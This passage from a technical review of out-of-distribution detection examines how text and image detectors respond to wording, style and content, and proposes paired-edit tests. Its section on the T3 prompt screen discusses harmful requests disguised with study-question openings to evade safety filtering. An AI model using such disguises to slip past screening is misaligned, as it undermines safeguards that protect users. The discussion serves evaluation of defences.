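Here zₛ holds the token's features, w is a learned direction, and β controls how unequal the weights are. AP-OOD uses many such directions. When β is zero, all tokens count equally, and for texts of equal length the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the detectors on Pythia-160M, a language model trained on a broad collection of text called the Pile.

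| AUROC | Twitter | Long-COVID articles | Clinical notes | 4chan | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 99.2% | 89.5% | 85.9% | 65.1% | 48.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.9% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 35.3% | 54.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5% | 70.6% | 75.6% | 39.3% | 59.4% |
| AP-OOD | 99.1% | 91.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

Perplexity was almost perfect on tweets but no better than chance on companies' annual reports. Tweets have unusual spelling and formatting, while the reports use conventional prose, which fits the idea that perplexity tracks phrasing. But the collections differ in both topic and style, so the table can't isolate the effect of meaning. Informal style doesn't fully explain the results either, because perplexity reached only 65% on posts from the forum 4chan.

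In another experiment, the summariser was trained on BBC articles, and the unfamiliar articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 97%, compared with 69% for Mahalanobis. Since all the articles are news, much of this gain may come from the publishers' different formats and habits. A user who wants alarms only for new subjects might not consider it an improvement.

For the same articles, the perplexity of the model's own summaries had an AUROC of only 42%. This may be partly because a model can assign very high probability to a stock phrase that has nothing to do with the article. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles.

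Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work. Companies often keep their training data secret, and the data are so broad that it is hard to find text that is clearly unfamiliar. The results may therefore not hold for the models behind today's assistants.

### Screening prompts for harmful requests

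*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD detection to screen prompts to a language model. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts and treats any prompt unlike them as potentially harmful, so developers don't have to anticipate every kind of attack.

T3 converts each prompt into features with three text encoders. For each encoder, it draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. It then records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside, and how many. This gives four numbers per encoder, or 12 in total, which T3 compares with the same numbers for safe prompts.

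| Safe text | Harmful text | AUROC of T3's two versions |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Toxic posts and comments (six collections) | 92% to 99% |
| General instructions | 46 harmful requests reworded as study questions (HILL) | 98% |
| Safe prompts from OR-Bench | Toxic prompts from OR-Bench | 91% to 93% |
| General instructions | BeaverTails prompts | 61% to 73% |
| General instructions | XSTest prompts | 58% to 68% |
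| Preferred responses from HH-RLHF | Rejected responses from HH-RLHF | About 50% |

Results on the six toxicity collections are weak evidence that T3 detects harm, because tweets and comments differ in form from instructions to an assistant, and T3 might also flag a polite tweet. Ganguly and colleagues also report AUROCs above 99% for harmful requests about computer code and human resources, and about 98% for toxic text in 14 languages. They conclude that harmful content leaves a consistent trace in the features, but to support this, they would also need to test harmless requests about code and harmless prompts in each language. Language can't be the whole explanation, since the AUROC for English was also 98%.

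The study questions have a similar weakness. Each one disguises a harmful request with an opening such as "I am studying chemistry", and T3 still detected nearly all of them. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that rewording doesn't fool T3. But if the general instructions seldom begin that way, T3 could have flagged the questions because of the opening itself. Testing T3 on harmless study questions with the same opening would show whether it did.

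OR-Bench provides the best evidence that T3 responds to content. Its safe and toxic prompts both sound risky, and T3 trained on 3,500 of the safe ones, so a risky-sounding style alone was not enough to make a prompt unusual. However, the safe and toxic prompts aren't matched in wording, so they may still differ in phrasing.

In the HH-RLHF test, where the wording was closest, every detector performed at about chance level. The cosine similarity between the features of a preferred and a rejected response was above 0.95. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because the preferred responses also contain a lot of toxic language. The labels are another problem, since a response can lose a comparison without being harmful. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the detectors' failure came from similar wording.

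Ordinary distance scores reversed the ranking on some prompts. For BeaverTails, they usually rated harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones, with an AUROC of 22% for the nearest-neighbour score and 25% for Mahalanobis.

T3's score for a prompt also depends on the other prompts in the test, because two of its four measures use them. In an experiment on four benchmarks, with the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the full method flagged at most 2% of safe prompts, compared with 21% to 35% without those two measures. The reported accuracy may therefore not hold for a service that receives only an occasional harmful prompt among many safe ones.

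### Paraphrases and minimal edits

A controlled test has to vary meaning and wording separately. For the assistant that handles only flights, a tester could start from "Please book me a flight to Rome" and write four variants:

| | Wording mostly kept | Wording mostly changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of request** | "Book me a flight to Rome, please" | "I need plane tickets for Italy's capital" |
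| **New kind of request** | "Please book me a taxi to Rome" | "My suitcase never turned up" |

A detector that responds to meaning should flag both requests in the bottom row, while one that responds to wording would flag both in the right-hand column. Comparing requests within a column shows the effect of meaning, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of wording.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows why a test needs all four variants. The paper examines systems that approve a rewritten text when the cosine similarity between its features and the original's is high enough. It compares faithful restatements with small edits that reverse the meaning. In one collection, with eight texts of each kind, every reversal was closer to its original than any restatement was to its own, so the AUROC was 0%. In a larger collection, the AUROC was 27%, with a 95% confidence interval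 of 11% to 44%.

The two groups also differ in wording, which could explain why the features seem to represent meaning backwards in those figures. The paper measures word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. "Please book me a flight to Rome" and "Please book me a taxi to Rome" share six of eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75. In texts that people write naturally, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements, so a similarity score that responded only to wording would do worse than chance. Comparing reversals with restatements of equal overlap would show whether the score responds to meaning.

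Individual examples suggest that any response to a change in meaning can be weak. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one was negated. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem negation blindness and points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. Nearest-neighbour detectors rely on the same kind of distance, so they could easily miss a negation too.

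Negation is one of several useful edits. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) also lists swapping who did what to whom and attaching a description to a different noun. For example, "The bank sued the customer" and "The customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so a detector can't distinguish them by vocabulary. Whether it should flag such an edit depends on the task. Both sentences are legal news, so a detector for new topics should accept both, but a system that checks summaries of court cases must tell them apart.

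Testers can produce edits automatically. *Sentence Smith* (2025) converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. A second model checks that the meaning changed as intended. The generated sentences are slightly less fluent than the originals, which could raise their perplexity regardless of meaning. It would be fairer to compare them with sentences generated from the unchanged graphs.

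Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled test of perplexity in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They studied whether language models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unfamiliar. They altered simple statements in several ways and used average perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B to measure how unfamiliar the wording was.

Typing errors, stray punctuation and the word order of the film character Yoda raised perplexity without changing the meaning. Negation reversed whether a statement was true but left the average perplexity about the same. Translation into French or Spanish also had no measurable effect, even though it changed nearly every word. The score therefore seems to depend on how familiar the phrasing is, not on how much the text differs from the original. In a related check with OLMo, a model whose training data are public, versions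 of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (correlation −0.69).

The result for negation is weaker than it looks, because the dataset contains both true and false statements. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and true statements have a perplexity of 10 and false ones 14. Negation turns each kind into the other, so the average stays at 12 even though every statement's perplexity changes by 4. To rule out such cancellation, a tester would have to compare each statement with its negation and report the results for true and false statements separately.

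Haller and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the model's internal features to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers worked as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the features carried information about truth that the average perplexity didn't show.

None of these studies tests an OOD score on all four combinations of meaning and wording. Haller and colleagues left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but use unusual enough wording. There is fairly strong evidence that perplexity reacts to form, but its response to a change of meaning in equally familiar wording is still largely unmeasured.

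## How can altered inputs show what a detector responds to?

A tester can vary meaning and appearance separately in images, just as the four versions of a flight request vary meaning and wording. The tester makes two altered copies of a photograph, one with new content and one with a new appearance, and compares how much each change moves the OOD score. Both copies share the original's camera, source and framing, which rarely match between two separate collections.

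### The paired test, step by step

1. Fix the threshold on clean ID images, for instance so that 5% of them raise an alarm.
2. Take other clean ID images that the classifier labels correctly, and record their scores.
3. Make a content version of each image, with a new object in place of the known one and the same lighting, surroundings and style.
4. Make an appearance version, with the same object in a new style.
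5. Ask people who haven't seen the scores whether each version shows a known class, and discard the failed edits.
6. Compute the two score changes:

content change = score(content version) − score(original)

appearance change = score(appearance version) − score(original)

If a detector tracks meaning, its score rises a lot when the content is edited and barely changes when only the appearance is edited. The tester should also report how many edited versions of each kind cross the threshold, because a score can rise and still stay below it. If the edits vary in strength, the tester can compute the slope of the score against edit strength. This is like the sensitivity measure of Long and colleagues, but for a fixed set of photographs.

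The clean images in the first step must be separate from those used to fit the detector. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a version of the Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance matrix for each class. With its threshold set on the images used to fit it, the detector flagged 100% of the images designed to evade a similar detector, but also 77% of new clean images. With a threshold set on separate clean images, it flagged none of the evasive ones.

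### The zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues carried out half of such a test when they introduced ImageNet-OOD, using one photograph of an ostrich, which is an ImageNet class. A ResNet-50 recognised the ostrich with about 100% confidence in the original and 98% after they applied a simple zoom. They then compared the scores of both versions with those of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | New objects rated less familiar than the original ostrich | New objects rated less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
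|---|---|---|
| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

After the zoom, ViM rated about 38% of the new objects as more familiar than the ostrich, compared with less than 5% for MSP. Any ViM threshold that accepts the zoomed ostrich therefore also accepts that 38%. The zoom changed neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer, so flagging the zoomed ostrich would be an error whether the detector is meant to find new content or wrong predictions.

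This is a single photograph, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a zoom has this effect. There is also no version of it with the content changed. To complete the test, Yang and colleagues would have to zoom in on a few hundred photographs and also replace the main object in each with one from outside ImageNet's classes. They would also need a threshold set on clean ImageNet photographs, because a ranking against new objects doesn't show whether the detector would flag the zoomed ostrich.

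### What each kind of edit isolates

Every edit changes both content and appearance, so the tester has to choose edits whose side effects don't matter for the question, or combine several edits with different side effects.

| Edit | Intended change | What stays the same | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replacement | The object | Surroundings and style | Seams, and new colours and textures |
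| Background exchange | The surroundings | The object | Seams and mismatched lighting |
| Style transfer | Texture and colour | Layout and main outlines | Loss of details that identify the object |
| Patch shuffling | The arrangement of parts | Pixel values and texture within each patch | Artificial edges between patches |
| Frequency filtering | Fine detail, if the filter blurs | Broad layout | Softer outlines and smaller files |
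| Texture-shape conflict | The match between an object's outline and its surface | The main outline | Colours and pieces of outline from the second object |

#### Objects and backgrounds

Replacing an object in an image is the most direct way to test whether a detector responds to content, but it is hard to automate. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that existing image editors produced some images that were nearly indistinguishable from the originals and others that differed too much from them.

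Damaging the known object is easier than replacing it. Mirzaei and colleagues choose which region to distort by favouring those that matter to a pre-trained network's response to both the original image and a lightly altered copy. Distorting a picture of a dog this way tests whether a detector flags a damaged dog, but not whether it would flag an intact fox.

Swapping backgrounds can test for either error. A detector should accept a known object in new surroundings and flag a new object in familiar surroundings. Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds results suggest that the second case is harder. ODIN missed 77% of empty scenes with familiar backgrounds, compared with 34% of unrelated images. A score based on correlations between features missed 58% of the empty scenes and under 1% of the unrelated images. However, the two groups contain different pictures. A paired test would change only the background,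 for example by showing the same boat on a lake and in a car park.

#### Style, texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. The paper used one style-transfer method for these training images and another for its test images, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single method. Someone testing a detector can use two methods for the same reason.

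Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid and rearranges the pieces. It keeps every pixel value, so a score that depends only on those values, such as Ahmed and Courville's pixel mixture, can't change. If a detector's score does change, it must depend on how pixels are arranged, although the new edges between patches could also cause the change.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measures how much texture and shape several of these edits remove from 800 ImageNet photographs. The texture measure combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail, and the shape measure compares edges before and after the edit. An unedited image scores 100% on both.

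| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling a 6×6 grid of patches | 100% | 18% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Bilateral filter, a blur that mostly spares edges | 52% | 80% |

Shuffling separates the two properties more cleanly than either filter. Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy classifiers kept after each edit. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy after 6×6 shuffling but 80% after bilateral filtering, so it depended more on local shape than on texture. After shuffling, people kept 76% of their original accuracy and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65%.

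*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) found the opposite in a network that locates objects in photographs. After three swaps of random patches inside each object, the network made the same prediction with similar confidence for most kinds of object. For example, it still classified one shark as an airplane. Three swaps leave much more of an object in place than a full shuffle does, which may explain the difference. A tester should therefore shuffle at several grid sizes.

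Blurring tests need an additional check, because a detector can respond to blur even when its network has learned nothing. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random, untrained weights. The detectors tended to rate heavily blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less unusual. New objects scored about the same as known ones. An untrained network hasn't learned any classes, so these responses to blur and noise can't depend on familiar content.

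Texture-shape conflict images combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The 2018 paper used them to argue that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) used them, along with images whose patches had been shuffled, to compare training sets. It found that training on restyled photographs made networks rely more on shape, and that training on edge maps did so even more.

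Burgert and colleagues object that the borrowed texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. It fills the background as well as the object, which gives the texture's class an unfair advantage. In OOD detection, conflict images can show which cue changes a score but not whether the detector is right, because nobody can say whether a boat made of chair fabric should be flagged.

### Images that only the classifier recognises

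Borji's main experiment tests three common scores on very strong alterations. An ordinary adversarial attack changes an image slightly to make the classifier wrong. Borji does the reverse and changes the image a great deal while keeping the classifier right:

f(x′) = y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε

Here x is an image that the classifier f labels correctly as y, x′ is the altered image, and ε is the minimum distance between them, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The method repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in y. Whenever the altered image comes within ε of the original, the method pushes it away again. For a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 5 levels out of 256, and a distance of 16 by about 74.

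The thresholds allow 5% false alarms on separate clean images. The ViT in the last row is a small model trained on CIFAR-10, and Borji made a separate set of altered images for it.

| Minimum distance from the original | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: correct predictions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People: correct answers | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| ResNet-18: flagged by MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
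| ResNet-18: flagged by energy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18: flagged by Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT: flagged by Mahalanobis | 1% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 50% |

The method searches for images that make the classifier certain, so MSP's failure follows almost directly. Images can lose nearly all recognisable content without being flagged, but the result doesn't show that this happens often in practice. MSP flagged 53% of ordinary SVHN house-number images, and Mahalanobis flagged 70%.

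The first column casts doubt on the apparent success of Mahalanobis. It flagged every image altered by a distance of 1, although people still recognised 88% of them, about the same as the 85% they recognised without alteration. A loss of recognisable content therefore can't explain these alarms, which would count as errors about appearance in a paired test. The figures for people come from only five participants, with 12 to 19 answers per column, but the gap between 0% and 100% for the detectors doesn't depend on those figures.

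Two other results also limit what we can conclude from the 100% detection rate. A nearest-neighbour score based on the angle between feature vectors flagged none of the altered images, so not every feature-based detector reacts to them. When Borji changed the method to also reduce the Mahalanobis distance, detection fell from 100% to 0%, even though the alterations were the same size.

Borji compared the altered images with copies that had random noise of the same size. A second network, VGG-11, recognised 49% of the altered CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 16 but only 15% of the noisy ones. The order was reversed on ImageNet photographs, where CLIP recognised 33% of the altered images and 61% of the noisy ones at the largest distance. Equal changes in pixel values can therefore remove very different amounts of content, so matching pixel distance alone doesn't ensure that a content edit and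 a style edit are similar in strength.

### Traces left by the editor

An edited photograph differs from the original in more than its content. Editing software may resize the image, compress it again, or pass the whole image through an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in compact form and then rebuilds it. A detector can flag the traces of this processing, much as Long and colleagues suspect that detectors recognise generated images by their artefacts. So if a detector flags a photograph to which an object has been added, that doesn't show that it responded to the object.

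The remedy is a third version of each photograph. The tester passes the unaltered photograph through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing, saves it in the same file format, and uses this control in place of the original:

effect of content = score(content version) − score(control)

Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, show how much difference a control can make. They study detectors of manipulated photographs, not OOD detectors, but the problem is the same. From 2,485 photographs they made 25,624 images, including many with new backgrounds, and gave each kind of edit its own control. For example, when a generator had made the new background, they passed the control through that generator's autoencoder and then restored the original subject.

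B-Free, a detector of AI-generated images, flagged 94% of the controls that had passed through an autoencoder but 35% of the untouched photographs. For new backgrounds from three generators, its AUROC was 92% to 100% against untouched photographs but 77% to 88% against the controls. Without the controls, B-Free would have appeared to recognise replaced backgrounds almost perfectly.

Even a difference in file format can make a control unreliable. In an earlier release of the dataset, the unaltered photographs were lossless files and the controls were JPEGs. A simple classifier that used only file properties such as format and size flagged 30% of the photographs and 100% of the controls. After Uluirmak and Kurban gave all versions of a photograph the same format and quality, the classifier flagged 89% of the photographs and 90% of the controls, so it no longer distinguished between them.

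*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control to study how a vision-language model answers questions about images. Removing an object changed the model's answer for 9.4% of 500 images, while editing the image with an instruction to change nothing changed it for 3.6%. When the model reasoned before answering, the rates were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removing the object changed more answers than the control edit in both cases, but a test without the control would have greatly overstated the object's effect.

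A control can also be processed more or less than the edited image it is compared with. An editor that changes nothing doesn't have to paint over a removed object, so its output may contain fewer traces than a real edit. B-Free showed the opposite problem when only a small object was added or removed. The autoencoder had processed the whole background of the control but little of the edited image, and the AUROC was 11%. If the content version replaces a known dog with a fox, a fairer control would replace it with another dog of the same breed, so that both versions have a newly painted region of about the same size.

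Testers can also reject bad edits automatically. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* discards an edit if more than 20% of the pixels change, or if less than half of the changed area lies on the intended object. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) similarly requires enough change inside the target region and little outside it, after allowing for slight shifts of the whole image.

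Only 36% of the candidate edits in one collection and 41% in another passed the first set of filtering rules, which favour small objects that are easy to remove. A detector's results on the remaining images may not hold for large objects, so a tester should report how many edits the filters rejected.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester takes 200 photographs of known classes and sets the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. The tester then makes three versions of each photograph: a content version with a new object, a style version that looks like a watercolour, and a control made with the same editor.

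| Version | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Control | 16 of 200 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| New object | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| New style | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25.0% to 37.7% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small shares:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share flagged, n is 200 and z is 1.96. For the new objects, this gives (0.0900 + 0.0096 ± 0.0408) / 1.0192, or 5.8% to 13.8%.

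To compare two versions, the tester should use the pairs. Let b be the number of photographs flagged only in the style version and c the number flagged only in the content version. The difference between the two shares is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table doesn't give b and c separately, but b − c must be 62 − 18 = 44. The interval is widest if no photograph was flagged in both versions, which would make b 62 and c 18. Even then, the difference is 22 ± 8 percentage points. By similar calculations, the new style is 23 ± 8 points above the control, and the new object only 1 ± 6 points.

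The detector makes both kinds of error. It misses about 86% of the new objects even at the top of the interval, and it flags at least a quarter of the known objects painted in watercolour. The control accounts for most of the difference between the 9% for new objects and the 5% for the originals, and the rest is too small to distinguish from zero, so the difference isn't good evidence of even a weak response to new objects.

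A lower threshold is unlikely to help the detector distinguish new objects from controls. If the scores of each version follow a bell curve with the same spread, the threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average original. The 9% alarm rate for new objects then implies that they raise the average score by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for the control. The AUROC for new objects against controls would be about 52%. The new style raises the average by 1.15 standard deviations, 0.91 more than the control, so the AUROC for watercolours against controls would be about 74%.

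The result applies only to these edits. A watercolour may be a bigger change than a new object, so the difference between 31% and 9% doesn't show that the detector is more sensitive to style in general. The intervals are also valid only if the 200 photographs are independent. If the tester made several edits of each photograph, they would have to group the edits by photograph when calculating the intervals.

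### Do simple statistics predict the score?

A paired test can show that a watercolour raises the score without showing why. The cause could be the style as a whole or something simpler, such as lower contrast or a smaller compressed file. To find out, the tester first fits a formula to the scores of clean ID images:

score = a + β₁L + β₂V + error

Here L is the compressed size in bits per colour value and V is the variance of the pixel values. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the formula explains using these two numbers, without any information about content. For likelihood, compressed size alone gave an R² of about 81% across the image collections of Serrà and colleagues. Compressed size and variance often rise together, which makes the individual estimates of β₁ and β₂ unreliable but doesn't affect R².

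The tester then applies the formula to the edited images. Suppose, in the invented example, that the score falls by 1.5 standard deviations for each additional bit and doesn't depend on variance. If the watercolours take up 0.4 fewer bits than the controls, the formula predicts a rise of 0.6 standard deviations. The observed rise was 0.91, so compressed size accounts for about two-thirds of it. If the images with new objects take up 0.05 fewer bits, the predicted rise is 0.08. This is slightly more than the observed 0.06, so compressed size accounts for the whole rise and leaves none to attribute to content.

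The tester can also fit the changes within pairs directly:

score change = γ + β₁ × (change in L) + β₂ × (change in V) + error

Both changes are measured relative to the control. For content edits, γ estimates how much a new object raises the score when compressed size and variance stay the same. If γ is clearly above zero, these two statistics don't explain the detector's whole response.

Other statistics may matter more for some detectors. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for unfamiliar images that detectors accept. Likelihood models accepted blurry images with large areas of a single shade, while a Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. The formula should therefore also include average colour and sharpness. It may also need squared terms, because a score that flags both very smooth and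 very rough images may show no overall trend as roughness increases.

A good prediction doesn't prove that the detector uses the statistic, since simple images may also tend to show particular objects. The tester can check by changing the statistic alone. For example, moving every pixel 20% of the way towards mid-grey multiplies the variance by 0.8² = 0.64 and leaves the object recognisable. If the score changes by about as much as the formula predicts, the detector probably responds to contrast. If the prediction is poor, the score could still depend on some other simple property that the tester left out.

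## What can be checked inside the model, and how do the results combine?

Testing a detector on edited images shows how much its score changes, but not whether the cause is the network's features or the formula that turns them into a score. A tester with access to the network can examine the features and the formula separately.

### The random-weights check

Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, proposed running a detector on a network with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so no image should count as more in-distribution than any other. They argue that the detector should therefore have an AUROC of about 50%.

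The tester gives the network new random weights, refits any statistics the detector takes from ID images, and measures the AUROC as usual. A single random network could respond to something by accident, so the tester should repeat this with several. The table gives the results for the five ResNet-50 networks, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data.

| Images treated as OOD | Typical AUROC with random weights |
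|---|---|
| Severely blurred photographs | Above 50% (rated as more unusual) |
| Severely noisy photographs | Below 50% (rated as more familiar) |
| Art, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | Below 50% |
| New classes (ImageNet-OOD) | About 50% |

The detectors also failed the check on two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, except for ViM on DenseNet-121.

Contrast may explain the results for blur and noise. In many networks without constant terms, halving all the inputs halves all the logits. Blur reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and noise increases it. If blurring an image lowers a random network's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, the top probability falls from 67% to 51%. The image then gets a more unusual MSP score, although the network has learned nothing. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't apply to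 scores that discard the length of the feature vector.

The 50% standard is arguably too strict for feature-based detectors. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores compare each image with ID images, even when the network is random. Random features still depend on the pixels, so a blurred photograph can reasonably score as unlike a set of sharp ones. Failing the check therefore doesn't prove that a detector's formula is incoherent.

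A failure in a random network doesn't prove that a trained detector responds for the same reason. Random networks tended to make art and toys look familiar, while trained networks made them look unusual. Because training reversed the response, the network's design alone can't explain why trained detectors flag art and toys.

Passing doesn't prove that a trained detector ignores appearance, because learned features can respond to styles that random features don't separate. Random networks do respond to blur and noise, so their AUROC of about 50% for new classes means that ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet are probably similar in such properties. A tester can check any new test set this way, and an AUROC of 20% would be as much of a warning as 80%. With 1,000 images in each group and no real difference between the groups, the AUROC would fall between about 47.5% and 52.5% in 95% of tests.

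### Running an oracle probe

The oracles that Li and colleagues trained on labelled ID and OOD features can also diagnose an engineer's own detector:

1. Record the features of known and new classes at the layer that the detector uses, with images from the same source.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and keep some images for testing. Put all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split.
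3. Measure the AUROC of the classifier and of the detector on the same test images.
4. Shuffle the training labels and repeat. The test AUROC should now be about 50%.

The separate test images are essential because a ResNet-50's 2,048 features are usually enough for a linear classifier to divide 1,000 training images perfectly into any two groups, even random ones.

If the oracle has a much higher AUROC than the detector, the scoring rule is probably the problem. If both are close to chance, the features may lack the information. Selecting the best feature directions for the Mahalanobis score, as Li and colleagues did, shows how much of any gap comes from irrelevant directions.

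The tester should try a more flexible classifier and earlier layers before concluding that the features are the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer of a vision transformer for detection depended on the images. Textures and corrupted photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers, while the new objects in the NINCO dataset were easiest to detect in the last layer.

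It also helps to leave some new classes out of the oracle's training. An oracle trained on foxes may detect other foxes but not bears. If it also detects bears, the features may contain a more general sign of novelty that a scoring rule could use. Otherwise, the engineer may need examples of each kind of new object.

#### Changing the scoring rule

If the oracle succeeds and the detector fails, a different score may help. Logit-based scores miss any change Δz in the features that the classifier's weights W map to zero:

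W(z + Δz) = Wz if WΔz = 0

A ResNet-50 converts 2,048 features into 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *CORE* (2026) combines an ordinary confidence score with a score for the part of the features that logit-based scores miss. Its average AUROC across five combinations of model and dataset was 84.9%, the highest of the methods compared, but it ranked first in only three of the five. A new score therefore needs the same tests as the old one.

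#### Changing the features

If the features lack the information, the network needs different training. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. They also trained the classifier's features to predict the parts of DINOv2's features that don't separate the known classes.

With ResNet-50 and the Mahalanobis score, this raised the average AUROC across eight collections from 91% to 96% for images from other domains, and from 72% to 78% for held-out classes. At 78%, the detector still makes many errors. The method is designed to preserve information about the domain, so there was less reason to expect it to help with new classes that look like the old ones.

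### What ID data alone can predict

An oracle needs OOD examples, which an engineer may not have. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also uses a measure that needs only ID features, called the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the features' variance that lies in direction i. If the variance is spread equally over seven directions, the effective rank is 7. A ResNet-50 trained on seven kinds of land use in satellite images had an effective rank of only 8.1, despite its 2,048 features. The extra training task raised this to 15.9.

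If the effective rank is close to the number of classes, the features may represent little besides the classes, but this doesn't prove that other information is gone. In 38 of 40 experiments with ordinary training, features outside the main class directions were larger on average for OOD images than for ID images. An oracle might be able to use this small difference.

#### Class structure and corruption

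In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) tried to predict which changes an encoder would detect well. Bhuyan trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 image features from CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and used the likelihood of an image's features under these models to detect OOD images.

The first measure, η², is the share of the variation in log-likelihood among ID images that their class explains:

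η² = variation between class averages / total variation

Suppose two cats have log-likelihoods of 10 and 12, and two dogs have 20 and 22. The overall average is 16, and the squared differences from it add up to 104. Replacing each value with its class average, 11 or 21, gives a sum of 100, so η² is 100/104, or about 0.96. Bhuyan proposes that a model with a high η² has learned differences between classes and should therefore be better at detecting new classes.

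The second measure, Δμ, is the average fall in log-likelihood when Bhuyan slightly blurs the ID images and adds noise. A large fall should predict good detection of corrupted images. Bhuyan tested each encoder's features both unscaled and rescaled to have equal spread.

| Encoder | η² | AUROC for CIFAR-100 | Δμ | AUROC for corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, rescaled | 0.096 | 84.1% | 282 | 90.7% |
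| CLIP, unscaled | 0.133 | 83.0% | 180 | 88.7% |
| DINOv2, rescaled | 0.243 | 96.3% | 81 | 56.8% |
| DINOv2, unscaled | 0.154 | 96.4% | 93 | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, rescaled | 0.109 | 77.0% | 4,171 | 98.1% |
| ResNet-50, unscaled | 0.071 | 69.7% | 691 | 92.6% |

The rank correlation was 0.77 between η² and the AUROC for CIFAR-100, and 1.0 between Δμ and the AUROC for corrupted images. However, the six rows come from only three encoders, which can be ordered in six ways, so a measure unrelated to detection would order them correctly one time in six. Predicting the AUROC for corrupted images from Δμ was also fairly easy, because the corrupted test images also include blur and noise.

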